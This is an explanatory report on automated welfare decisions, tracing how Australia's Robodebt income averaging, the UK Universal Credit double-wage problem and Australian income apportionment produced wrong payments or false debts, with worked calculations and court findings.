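# Automated welfare decisions without human oversight: how they fail, and what testing before launch can catch

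## What does it mean to automate a welfare decision?

An automated welfare decision is one that takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Welfare benefits are regular payments from the state to people who are out of work, ill, disabled, retired or raising children on little money. Each claim requires decisions about whether the person qualifies, how much to pay, and whether any past payment must be repaid. Officials once did all of this from paper files. Computers first took over the arithmetic and the letters, and in many countries they now decide the outcome as well.

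The line between automated and human decisions is hard to draw. The Australian legal scholar Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts software that replaces a human decision but not software that only aids one. By that test he includes Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false debts against 526,000 people. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement", but does not define "substantial". An official who clicks "approve" on hundreds of screens a day is involved but may not be judging the cases, since people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it (automation bias).

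In a 2024 briefing released in May 2025, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2025) reported that 33 of its processes included automated decisions. Its website listed only two of them in October 2025, as the ministry confirmed in reply to an information request (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). Some are probably missing because they predate the ministry's 2022 standard, which includes a duty to publish and applies to new processes. Others may be missing because of confusion about what counts as an automated decision. In July 2025 the ministry wrote that an employee always makes the decision to grant a benefit (Ministry of Social Development, 2025), but two weeks later it gave the granting of the Winter Energy Payment, a heating supplement, as an example of an automated decision (Ministry of Social Development, 2025).

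### The steps of a decision

Take an invented benefit that pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $150 a fortnight and lose nothing, and each dollar above that cuts the payment by 50 cents. Someone who earns $350 is $200 over the line, loses $100 and receives $400. At earnings of $1,150 the payment reaches zero. To pay this person correctly, an agency has to do five things:

1. Gather the facts. The agency learns from the claimant, an employer or the tax office that the person earned $350 in this fortnight.
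2. Test entitlement. It checks the conditions of the benefit, such as age, residence and being available for work.
3. Calculate the amount: 500 − 0.5 × (350 − 150) = 400.
4. Notify the person of the result, the reasons and the way to challenge it.
5. Pay, or recover. The agency sends $400. If it had already sent $500 because the earnings came to light late, it has overpaid by $100 and may reclaim the money.

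Software can carry out any of these steps on its own. For example, a decision is automated if nobody looks at the case between when an earnings record arrives and when the payment changes, even if the calculation is simple. If a caseworker gathers the facts by telephone, uses a program to calculate the payment and then approves it, the decision is not automated.

A mistake in one step affects the steps that follow. Suppose someone types the earnings as $530 instead of $350. The program subtracts $150, cuts the benefit by half the remainder and pays $310, which is $90 too little. A test of the calculation alone would find nothing wrong, because the arithmetic is correct.

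### Why real schemes are harder

The invented benefit has one condition on income and no exceptions, but its accounting period still causes trouble. Suppose two people each earn $300 over four weeks. One earns $150 in each fortnight and receives $500 twice, or $1,000 in all. The other earns the whole $300 in the first fortnight and receives $425 and then $500, or $925. Both results are correct under the rule, but a yearly or monthly income figure does not show this difference in timing. The agency needs to know when each dollar was earned, and people with casual shifts may not know this themselves until the payslip comes.

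Even a simple rule can need many exceptions. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) sets out a plan for yearly reviews in which the computer stops a payment if the recipient does not respond by the due date. The ministry proposed exceptions for people in hospital for more than 13 weeks, people in residential care, major system outages, local emergencies and epidemics. It also proposed extensions of up to 20 working days for people who needed more time to respond, and individual exemptions for people who could not respond even with more time.

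A computer can apply the hospital exception only if someone has recorded the hospital stay. Missing records most affect people who have recently moved house, separated from a partner, lost a job or fallen ill, because their files still describe their earlier circumstances. Getting extra time often depends on the recipient as well. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, allows up to 40 more working days for late medical evidence if there is a good reason and the person gets in touch before their current medical coverage expires (*Modernising our processes*, 2026). Someone too ill to call may have a very good reason and still miss the deadline for asking.

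Discretion is even harder to automate. Deciding whether a reason is "good" takes judgement, as do many decisions about penalties. RNZ (2025) reported in April that the New Zealand Law Society and the Salvation Army both wanted Parliament to drop a clause on automated decisions from a bill on benefit sanctions. The Law Society was worried about decisions that require evaluative judgement, such as those on compulsory money management or community work. The Salvation Army pointed to addiction, mental illness and unstable housing, which a form rarely captures.

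One way around the problem is to rewrite the law so that it leaves less to judgement. The ministry had been using discretionary powers to review benefits, request information and stop payments automatically. It proposed that the law should require a review at least every 52 weeks for certain benefits, replacing an official's choice with a fixed deadline. This makes the process easier to code, but the circumstances that once called for discretion still arise, and exceptions, exemptions and extensions now have to cover them.

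People also disagree about which decisions are simple. In May 2026, New Zealand's Parliament passed a law that allows the ministry to approve automated systems for "any decision" under specified provisions, as 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported. The government says automation will handle only straightforward cases. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*, a campaigning piece, objects that "straightforward" has no fixed meaning and that the ministry itself decides which cases qualify. The objection has force, because a rule that stops a benefit after an unanswered letter is easy to apply even when it may be hard to judge why the letter went unanswered.

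### Written rules and learned models

A rule-based system applies rules that people have written, and always gives the same output for the same input. The invented benefit is one line of such rules. If the result is wrong, a programmer can find the line responsible, and a lawyer can compare it with the statute.

A learned model is software whose behaviour developers fit to past data. It picks up patterns from earlier cases, such as a combination of addresses and jobs that marks a claimant for a second look, without anyone writing them down as rules. The usual example in welfare is a model that scores fraud risk. For the claimant who reports $350, a rule-based system calculates $400, whereas a risk model might estimate a 0.8 chance that the report is false. That score is a prediction from other people's cases and doesn't establish what this person earned. Language models, which generate text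 from patterns in very large collections of writing, are also learned models, and can word their answer to the same question differently each time.

Both kinds are in use. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from a research project in eight European countries, describes systems ranging from fixed decision trees to risk scores and language models. Some are fully automated, while others leave part of the work to caseworkers. New Zealand's ministry describes its automated decisions as simple rules and excludes generative AI, the type behind chatbots. Simple rules can still go wrong, as they did in Robodebt, which did not learn from data but used a calculation that did not match the law.

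### Where a person can stand

The question of whether there is "a human in the loop" hides four quite different arrangements.

A person can decide every case while a computer supplies the records and calculations. New Zealand handled penalties this way in August 2025, when the Ministry of Social Development said that a staff member must always manage a failure to meet obligations and any resulting sanction. This arrangement is the most expensive, and its value depends on whether the official has the time and evidence to disagree with the computer's output.

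A cheaper design than having staff check every decision is to automate the favourable ones and have a person check each adverse decision before it takes effect. An adverse decision is one that refuses, cuts, stops or reclaims a payment, or imposes a penalty. Work and Income's *Automated Decision-Making for Jobseeker Support reapplications* describes such a process. The computer renews the unemployment benefit only if the claimant has confirmed their circumstances, sent in the form on time, reported no changes, has no partner, and has recently attended a seminar or talked to staff about work. The computer never declines anyone. Staff process all other claimants, so a gap in the records leads to a conversation with staff instead of an automatic loss of payment.

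People can also monitor the results without reviewing each case before a decision is made. They check a sample of decisions against the evidence and look for sudden jumps in refusals or debts. The ministry's standard requires regular monitoring in proportion to the risk, and a compliance review at least every three years. Monitoring can reveal a fault that no single case would show, but it helps the people already affected only if someone goes back and corrects their cases.

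Finally, an automated decision may take effect without any human involvement unless the claimant appeals. Under the ministry's standard, a human must conduct the review and have the power to correct the decision, and may look beyond the automated part of the process. These safeguards help claimants who appeal, but the automated decision stands for everyone else, including people who never opened the letter or who assumed that the agency must be right.

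An agency can combine these arrangements, and the sensible mix depends on what a mistake does.

### Two kinds of error

A false flag is a correct claim that a system marks as wrong or suspicious, and a missed error is a wrong claim that it lets through. Tightening a check usually reduces missed errors but adds false flags.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 claims, 200 are wrong. A check catches 90 per cent of the wrong claims but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore flags 180 wrong claims and 490 correct ones, so nearly three in four flagged claims are correct. A flag might lead to a request for a payslip, or it might stop the money a claimant needs for rent. The same check can therefore do little harm or a lot, depending on what the agency allows a flag to trigger.

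The main reason to treat adverse and favourable decisions differently is that a wrongful cut immediately harms someone who probably has little money saved, and that person has to notice, understand and prove the mistake. A wrongful payment costs the public money, which the agency may be able to recover later, but it can also leave the recipient in debt. If the claimant who earns $350 receives the full $500 for ten fortnights, they will owe $1,000 that they may not have expected to repay.

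Failing to pay is also an error, and no fraud check tests for it. In August 2026, Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* reported a union's concern about wrongly suspended payments and about thousands of pensioners who had missed the Winter Energy Payment. The union also blamed job cuts and rushed law changes, so the episode is weak evidence about automation itself.

A system's default can determine which kind of error it tends to make. When a dependent child in New Zealand turned 18 and the caregiver did not answer the ministry's letter, the computer used to keep the child on the caregiver's benefit until the end of the year, so some families were paid for children who had already left school. Under the 2026 changes, Work and Income writes to caregivers 25 working days before the birthday, and the computer removes the child if they send no information. The ministry expected the new default to make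 correct payment more likely because fewer families would be overpaid. Whether it does depends on how many of the caregivers who don't reply have a child still at school.

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compares six American state and county programmes and argues that the decisive feature of a system is who bears the burden of false positives (his term for false flags). The system works as support when the state bears it, and as control when recipients do. Six cases are too few to establish how common either pattern is, but it is still worth asking of any design who bears the burden of a mistake until it is corrected.

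### The case for automation

The strongest argument for automating welfare decisions is their volume. Over 900,000 people receive the Winter Energy Payment, and the Ministry of Social Development estimated that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. Each would have to process about 38 grants per working day, even though eligibility mostly follows from already receiving another benefit. The ministry also processed over 400,000 medical certificates for jobseekers in the year to July 2024. It argued that applicants would wait longer if staff had to handle all such work, and waiting can push people into hardship. Automatic grants also spare people from applying, which some young Māori mothers have described as stressful and stigmatising when done face to face.

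The budget tables in the Ministry of Social Development's *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes* show operating spending about $158 million lower in total by 2028/29. The ministry's impact statement says the forecast savings include those from more eligibility checks, more people on the correct rate, and more suspensions and cancellations. Some of the stopped payments will be money that people weren't entitled to, but others may have been wrongly flagged, and the budget tables don't separate the two.

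Caseworkers misread payslips, forget exceptions, use last year's threshold, and treat similar people differently when they are busy. A rule-based system gives identical claims identical answers, which is fairer when the rule and the facts are right. It is hard to say how much fairer without error rates for staff and software on the same cases. The ministry's argument is more about delays than staff errors, and it conceded that a staff member might make a more considered decision in cases of children turning 18.

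Consistency also means that one mistake can affect many more people. A caseworker who believes that the free allowance in the invented benefit is $100, not $150, pays $375 to each client who earns $350, until a colleague or client gets the mistake corrected. The same mistake in software underpays everyone in the country with those earnings on the same day. Dedyaev adds that an official can relax a rule for one person, while changing a coded rule requires redesigning the system. A redesign corrects later payments just as quickly, but someone first has to discover that $375 is wrong.

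## How did Robodebt turn annual income into false debts?

Robodebt wrongly assumed that people on benefits across Australia earned the same amount every fortnight. Their benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the department running the scheme used tax records that often gave only a yearly total. It divided that total evenly across the fortnights, treated the result as the person's actual income in each one, and demanded repayment from people who had received more than that income allowed. This method, called income averaging, requires only simple division.

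The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up by the Australian government in 2022, published its report in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which compares the scheme with the process it replaced.

### The old process and the new one

Two departments shared the work. Human Services paid the benefits, while Social Services looked after the policy and the law.

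For some years before Robodebt, Human Services had used data matching to compare the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. At that time, a mismatch was only a reason to open a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was an easy explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more detail about what it had paid. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

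In its May 2015 budget, the government adopted a plan to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. At 20,000 files a year, that would have taken about 43 years. The government expected the reviews to save A$1.1 billion before costs, or roughly A$1,270 each, and an officer's enquiries with an employer could cost a good part of that. Human Services therefore planned to run most reviews entirely online, with as little staff work as possible. It released the online system to a limited group in July 2016 and rolled it out fully in September.

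In the royal commission's view, the main change was that Human Services now treated the tax record as the primary evidence of a person's earnings, and could raise a debt from it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The reviews also went back about five years, whereas the old ones had been annual. Officials seem to have reasoned that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches must include a great deal of uncollected debt. But a mismatch can have an innocent explanation, and officers had already checked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each of those years, which probably accounted for most of the money owed.

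From September 2016 Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain a mismatch, a figure people sometimes mistakenly quote as a count of debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services reported that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt. At that rate, a week's letters would lead to about 16,000 debts once the reviews were finished. Robodebt's total of 794,000 debts in about four years is also too low for 20,000 a week, which would have passed a million within a year.

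The scheme's error rate was higher than critics said at the time. They counted only the other 20 per cent of letters as errors, which treated every averaged debt as correct.

### From tax record to debt

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year. The job then ends, and they earn nothing for the other 13 fortnights. They truthfully report zero earnings each fortnight and correctly receive the invented $500 benefit. Some years later, the new process is applied to their file.

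1. The tax record. The employer has told the tax office that it paid this person $26,000. It has also given a period of employment, but it did not have to be more precise than the financial year, so it gave the whole year.
2. The mismatch. A computer compares the $26,000 with the earnings that the person declared while on benefit, which come to zero. Both records are accurate. The person simply had no reason to report wages from months in which they were not claiming.
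3. The letter. Human Services writes to the person and tells them to go online and explain the difference.
4. No answer. The letter goes to an old address, or to an online account that the person stopped checking when the benefit ended. Answering might not have helped. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was right, and the department gave them no warning that it would use this answer to average their income.
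5. The averaged income. The computer divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights and gets $1,000.
6. The debt. On earnings of $1,000 the benefit falls by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425, which leaves $75. The person received $500 in each of 13 fortnights, so the computer finds an overpayment of 13 × $425 = $5,525.

The person owes nothing, but if they are on a benefit again, Human Services deducts the false debt from their payments. Otherwise they have to agree to a repayment plan, and if they don't respond, the department can send debt collectors or take their tax refund.

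Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case forced the government to admit that the method was unlawful, had almost the same history. The Conversation reports that she told the royal commission she had worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year and then stopped to study. She claimed Austudy, a student benefit, only for the second six months, but Human Services averaged her pay over all twelve.

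Exact employment dates would have prevented the false debt in this example. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation as spreading a year's pay over all the fortnights of the year. The royal commission's account differs slightly in that the computer often used whatever period the employer had given. If the employer had entered July to December, the computer would have put $2,000 into each fortnight of work and nothing into the fortnights on benefit. But exact dates do not help someone whose pay varies while they are claiming.

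### When averaging creates a debt and when it hides one

A casual worker might claim the $500 benefit all year and earn $2,600 every second fortnight. The benefit reaches zero when fortnightly earnings reach $1,150, so the worker receives nothing in the 13 fortnights they work and $500 in each of the other 13, for a correct total of $6,500. Their earnings for the year are $33,800, an average of $1,300 a fortnight. Because that average is also above $1,150, the worker appears to have been entitled to no benefit all year, and the whole $6,500 becomes a false debt.

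If the pay is only $1,000 in every second fortnight, the correct reduction is $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525 over the year. The average is $500 a fortnight, which gives a reduction of 0.5 × (500 − 150) = $175 in each of 26 fortnights, or $4,550. In this case, averaging understates the reduction by $975.

| Pattern of work | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit on averaged income | Result of averaging |
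|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, on benefit for the other half | $6,500 | $975 | False debt of $5,525 |
| On benefit all year, $2,600 in every second fortnight | $6,500 | $0 | False debt of $6,500 |
| On benefit all year, $1,000 in every second fortnight | $7,475 | $8,450 | Reduction too small by $975 |

The difference comes from the two thresholds in the benefit rule. The first $150 of fortnightly income doesn't reduce the benefit, and at $1,150 the benefit reaches zero. The worker on $2,600 therefore has $1,450 in each working fortnight that cannot reduce the benefit further. Averaging moves this surplus into the idle fortnights, when the worker was due the full benefit, and so creates a debt.

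The worker on $1,000 has no surplus, but leaves the $150 free allowance unused in each of 13 idle fortnights. Averaging spreads earnings into those fortnights and uses up the allowance, which lowers the calculated debt by 13 × 0.5 × $150 = $975. If this worker had reported none of their earnings, they would owe $5,525, and a bill based on the average would be $975 too low.

The errors from averaging cancel out when income stays between the two thresholds. Someone whose income alternates between $300 and $700 loses $75 and then $275 in benefits, the same total as losing $175 twice at the average income of $500.

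This last result, and the one for the worker on $1,000, depend on adding up the whole year and letting fortnights with too little benefit offset those with too much. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the agency looked for individual fortnights in which the average was higher than the income the person had reported, and demanded money for those. If an agency does this without giving credit for the other fortnights, averaging harms nearly everyone whose pay varies. The worker on $1,000, who reported everything honestly, would be billed 13 × $175 = $2,275, and the person who alternates between $300 and $700 would be billed $1,300.

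Averaging is harmless if a person claims all year and earns the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients did. For the royal commission, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data on people who received benefits between 2010-11 and 2018-19, and he summarised the results in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was about 5 per cent for Austudy and for Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. More than 80 per cent of the people whose income varied had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

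Many people also claimed for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015-16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year. Only 20 to 40 per cent of people on Newstart and Youth Allowance, who made up three-quarters of those affected by Robodebt, had any earnings while on benefit. So Amato's pattern of working first and claiming benefit afterwards was probably common.

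The department had a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging income differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand.

### The burden of proof

Human Services used to look for evidence of a person's earnings before asking for money back. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. The department gave the recipient an income figure and a period, and raised the debt unless the recipient provided details that contradicted this information.

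This was often impossible. The department asked about pay from up to five years earlier, but its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, others were unhelpful, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The debt notices also did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not easily tell which payslip would disprove it.

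Human Services also made itself hard to reach by phone. Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's number so that people would have to respond online, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The department wrote "You need to tell us" in the letters, although it had not issued them under any of the legal provisions that would have compelled an answer.

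Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the pilots, so there was little reason to expect that most recipients would correct their records. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online process had debts from averaging, 99,404 people in all.

Officials defended averaging as a last resort. They said that every recipient had been given a chance to correct the record, and that an agency is entitled to decide on the best evidence available. This defence has some merit. Recipients usually know more about their own work than an agency does, and a benefits system could recover hardly any overpayments if it had to drop every case in which the recipient didn't reply.

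But a recipient's failure to reply is very little evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight, because they may have moved house rather than hidden their wages. Under the old process, the department asked the employer, which it had the power to do. The royal commission replied to the legal argument that the best available evidence still has to be capable of supporting the decision. An annual total with no dates cannot support a finding about a fortnight, however many times the agency has written to the recipient.

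The department also added a 10 per cent penalty to the debt, which it called a "recovery fee". For the half-year worker in the example, the fee would add $552.50 and bring the bill to $6,077.50. To impose it lawfully, Human Services had to conclude that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The commission found no sign that anyone had considered whether there were grounds for this. Later internal advice seems to have been based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something, so the department used the average to establish both the debt and the offence.

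### What the law required

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help in the fortnights when they had little or no pay. The Act allowed a form of averaging in specific circumstances. Officers had also used averaging occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and when other information suggested regular pay. In June 2014 staff at Human Services cited one of the Act's provisions in an internal paper as authority for using averaging much more widely. The royal commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the provision.

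Lawyers at Social Services reached a different view later that year. They advised that a debt from annual averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", as quoted by the Attorney-General's Department. Separate policy advice included a warning that the amounts might be wrong.

Human Services put the plan to ministers in February 2015, in a briefing paper that recorded Social Services' advice that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the paper on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal which stated that no legislation was required. They avoided the problem of averaging by leaving it out of the proposal, which also falsely stated that the method of assessing income and calculating payments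 would stay the same.

To change the law, Parliament would have had to retrospectively alter the basis on which people had claimed and received benefits years before. The commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition.

The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during his 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The anti-corruption commission found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

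Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The anti-corruption commission makes findings on the balance of probabilities, but it concluded there was not enough admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the key admissions came from its own investigation and were inadmissible in a criminal court.

Two Federal Court cases ended the use of averaging as the only basis for a debt. In the first, Masterton, government lawyers told Human Services in March 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied. The department then recalculated Masterton's debt from other evidence and arrived at zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But it also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion.

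The September 2019 opinion was that averaged tax data could not show that a debt existed, or how large it was, without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported. Averaging gives the correct income for each fortnight only under those conditions.

The government then settled the second case, Amato. On 27 November 2019, with both parties' agreement, the court made an order declaring that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Carney, citing the order, describes such decisions as legally "irrational", which in administrative law means that no evidence could support them. Because the parties had settled, no judge decided the question after hearing both sides argue it. The government had already conceded the point eight days earlier, when the responsible minister announced that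 it would no longer raise debts based solely on tax data.

### How many people, and how much money

According to figures Carney takes from the royal commission's report, Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. That averages about A$2,200 per debt and A$3,300 per person. Refunds to some 381,000 people made up A$746 million of the total.

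An earlier Senate report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The two dollar amounts are close, but the counts of people differ by more than 90,000. The later figure is probably better because it rests on the royal commission that the Senate report was arguing for.

People who had paid began a class action in November 2019, on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General told ministers that they had no chance of defeating one of its main arguments, that the government had unjustly enriched itself. The government then announced the refunds, and it settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

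A second settlement in September 2025 added A$475 million in compensation. Carney puts the settlement's full cost at A$548.5 million, presumably including legal and administrative expenses, and the total for the whole affair at A$2.4 billion. His two main figures add up to only A$2.3 billion, so the total probably also includes the compensation and costs of the first class action.

These sums do not measure all of the harm. The refund totals exclude people who spent weeks proving that they owed nothing. The royal commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. Some recipients had been overpaid, but they could not get clear information about how much they owed or why. Nobody knows how many of those debts were too small to be worth collecting.

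### Did automation cause the harm?

In his survey of the research, Carney finds that writers largely agree about the harm Robodebt did but divide over how much to attribute to law, to bureaucracy and to technology. Popular accounts tend to blame the computer, and the name Robodebt suggests the same. *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, a magazine guide by Field, describes the scheme's use of algorithms under the heading "The failure of machines". Paul Henman, an Australian scholar of digital government, took the opposite view in a 2025 article whose title includes the claim that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure". Carney cites the article for its criticism of a public service too eager to give ministers what they wanted.

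The online system also had technical faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. It mishandled some allowances, had trouble accepting documents, and sometimes went down. Better engineering would have fixed all these faults but removed none of the false debts in the worked examples, which come from dividing the income correctly and then applying the benefit formula correctly.

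The dates also support Henman. Human Services began using averaging on a large scale in July 2015, in a manual programme that started a year before the online system existed. In early 2017, after weeks of hostile news coverage, the minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before any debt calculation that used averaging, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years. The department also had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries because the online system worked so badly. People therefore worked on Robodebt before, during and after its most automated period, and the false debts continued because they were also using averaging.

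The royal commission also described the human pressure behind the method, including a strong drive for savings, a minister who had called himself a "welfare cop", and officials who felt they just had to get the proposal through. Lawyers had identified the central defect before anyone built the online system.

Even so, automation contributed to the harm. Officers had been able to review only about 20,000 files a year, which by itself kept the number of possible mistakes low, and the online system removed that limit. A method that staff had used occasionally, with some knowledge of the person's work, became standard for anyone who failed to reply. Automation also gave the government much of its reason to adopt the plan, because the promised savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases.

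Henman's view better explains why the debts were false, although automation is much of the reason there were so many. If Human Services had automated the matching and the letters but still required pay records before raising a debt, it would have had a very large number of unexplained mismatches. That would have left a costly shortfall in the budget, but people like Amato would not have received a bill.

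## What goes wrong when software applies a simpler rule than the law or the person's needs require?

Robodebt spread a year's pay evenly over fortnights in which people had earned very different amounts. Other agencies worked from real payslips and long disability assessments but still got payments wrong, because their rules oversimplified the timing of income or the judgement of how much help a person needs.

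### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it over monthly assessment periods, starting from the date of the claim. Employers report wages to the tax office as they pay them. The computer counts each wage in the period in which it arrived, and adjusts the award without an official looking at the case.

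Danielle Johnson, whose case the Court of Appeal decided in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), was a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods each began on the last day of a month. In 2018, her February wage came on 28 February. Her March wage came on Thursday 29 March because the next day was Good Friday and the 31st was a Saturday. Both wages fell in the period from 28 February to 30 March, and the next period had none.

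Johnson could receive up to about £950 a month. As a parent, she also had a work allowance, which in 2018 let her earn £192 before her benefit fell. Each pound she earned above that reduced her award by 63 pence.

| Wages in the period | Earnings counted | Award |
|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | 950 − 0.63 × (472 − 192) = £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | 950 − 0.63 × (944 − 192) = £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £950.00 |

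These results are close to Johnson's own records, which show awards of about £750, £480 and over £900. Her figures in the department's table differed somewhat, but the swings were just as obvious.

Johnson receives £1,547.20 in benefit over two ordinary months, but only £1,426.24 over a month with two wages and a month with none. The £120.96 she loses is 63 per cent of the allowance that she cannot use in the month without a wage. On the 2018 calendar this happened four times, a loss of about £484. Her own estimate was £500 a year.

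The parties discussed averaging as one fix. It would have given the right answer here because Johnson, unlike most people affected by Robodebt, earned the same amount every month.

The swings also did harm that doesn't show up in a yearly total. Another claimant in the case, Erin Barrett, fell about £1,800 behind on her rent and had to use a food bank. Claire Woods gave up her plan to become an occupational therapist because the health service pays on the last working day of the month. She took jobs at a livestock auction and a café instead, which paid on dates less likely to cause the swings. The claimants couldn't fix the problem by closing their claims and starting again, because a new claim within six months kept the old claim's dates.

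### Why the refusal to adjust was irrational

A lower court had ruled in 2019 that the department was misreading its own regulations. The regulations required earnings to be "based on" the amounts received in a period, and the judges thought this left room to move a wage to the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance", which meant the software was applying the rule correctly. The court reasoned that officials would otherwise have to work out which month every bonus, commission and advance to a tradesman was for, when the regulations were meant to let a computer do the calculation.

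The claimants won on a different ground, that no reasonable public authority could have made the department's choice. This is a very high bar in English law. The department accepted that the effect on these claimants was arbitrary and served no policy. It argued that a system for millions of people needs clear lines and that some people will always fall on the wrong side of them. Automation also saved money and let awards respond quickly to changes in people's lives. One official said that changing the calculator would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum at £7.35 million. Correcting a claim by hand would take an hour and a half.

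Lady Justice Rose agreed that clear lines are necessary, but she did not accept that this one could not be moved. Weekends and bank holidays are known decades ahead, so a computer could recognise when someone's payday coincides with the end of their assessment period and move the second of two similar wages into the next period. The regulations already contained many narrow exceptions, and the department had added some of them after launch without, in her words, "fatally upsetting the computer". The effect also undermined the benefit's purpose, since some of the claimants had concluded that life would be easier if they stopped working. Lord Justice Underhill added that hard results in individual cases would not make a system irrational, but this problem was common and predictable, and the people it harmed could do nothing to avoid it.

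The evidence on cost also looks weaker than the department suggested. The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. Correcting each case once by hand, at an hour and a half each, would take 127,500 hours, or about a year's work for 75 full-time staff. That is a lot of work, but the department had already spent £1.3 billion on the computer system.

From 16 November 2020, new regulations allowed the department to move a monthly wage into another assessment period. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) puts the share of working claimants affected at under 1 per cent, which implies far fewer people than the court's figure. It also predicts no significant impact on the public sector, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier warnings of a rebuild from scratch.

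The legal scholar Jed Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system. The problem did start there, but by the time the case reached court, the design was also law. The department had wanted a calculation that needed no human judgement and had written regulations to match.

### One payslip, two fortnights

Australia timed income differently. Until 7 December 2020, its benefits agency had to count income in the fortnight when a person "first earned, derived or received" it. For an employee, that was normally the fortnight when they did the work. This was fairer to someone whose employer paid late, but the agency had to know which days the person worked, and many payslips didn't show that.

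Matthew Chaplin was a casual worker at a grocery store who received a benefit called Youth Allowance. His benefit fortnights began on a Thursday, while his payslips covered a week from Monday to Sunday. For the week of 4 to 10 August 2014 he earned $473.55, which his employer paid on 14 August. One benefit fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August and another began the next day, so the money could count towards either fortnight or be split between them.

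In such cases the agency, now called Services Australia, used a method known as income apportionment. It divided the pay on the payslip by the number of days the payslip covered, here $473.55 ÷ 7 = $67.65 a day. It then assigned three days' pay, $202.95, to the earlier fortnight and four days' pay, $270.60, to the later one, even though Chaplin might have worked all his hours on the Monday and Tuesday, or all of them at the weekend.

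Income apportionment is similar to the income averaging in Robodebt but milder, because the agency had evidence that the person had really received the money and was usually guessing about a few days instead of a year. The error can help or hurt the person. Under the invented benefit described earlier, with a $150 free allowance and a 50-cent reduction for each dollar above it, someone who earns $473.55 entirely in the later fortnight and has no other income should have their benefit reduced by $161.78. Apportionment applies the free allowance twice and reduces the benefit by only $86.78. But if they did the work in the earlier fortnight, and had already earned too much in it to receive any benefit, the extra wages should cost them nothing. Apportionment moves $270.60 into the next fortnight and creates a false debt of $60.30.

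As Commonwealth Ombudsman, Anderson (2023) reported in *Lessons in lawfulness* that the agency had been apportioning income unlawfully since at least 2003. He put the number of cases then waiting for a decision at about 100,000, made up of some 13,000 paused debt reviews and 87,000 possible debts that the agency had not yet raised. That number excludes cases already decided, and nobody had yet worked out how many of the waiting cases were wrong.

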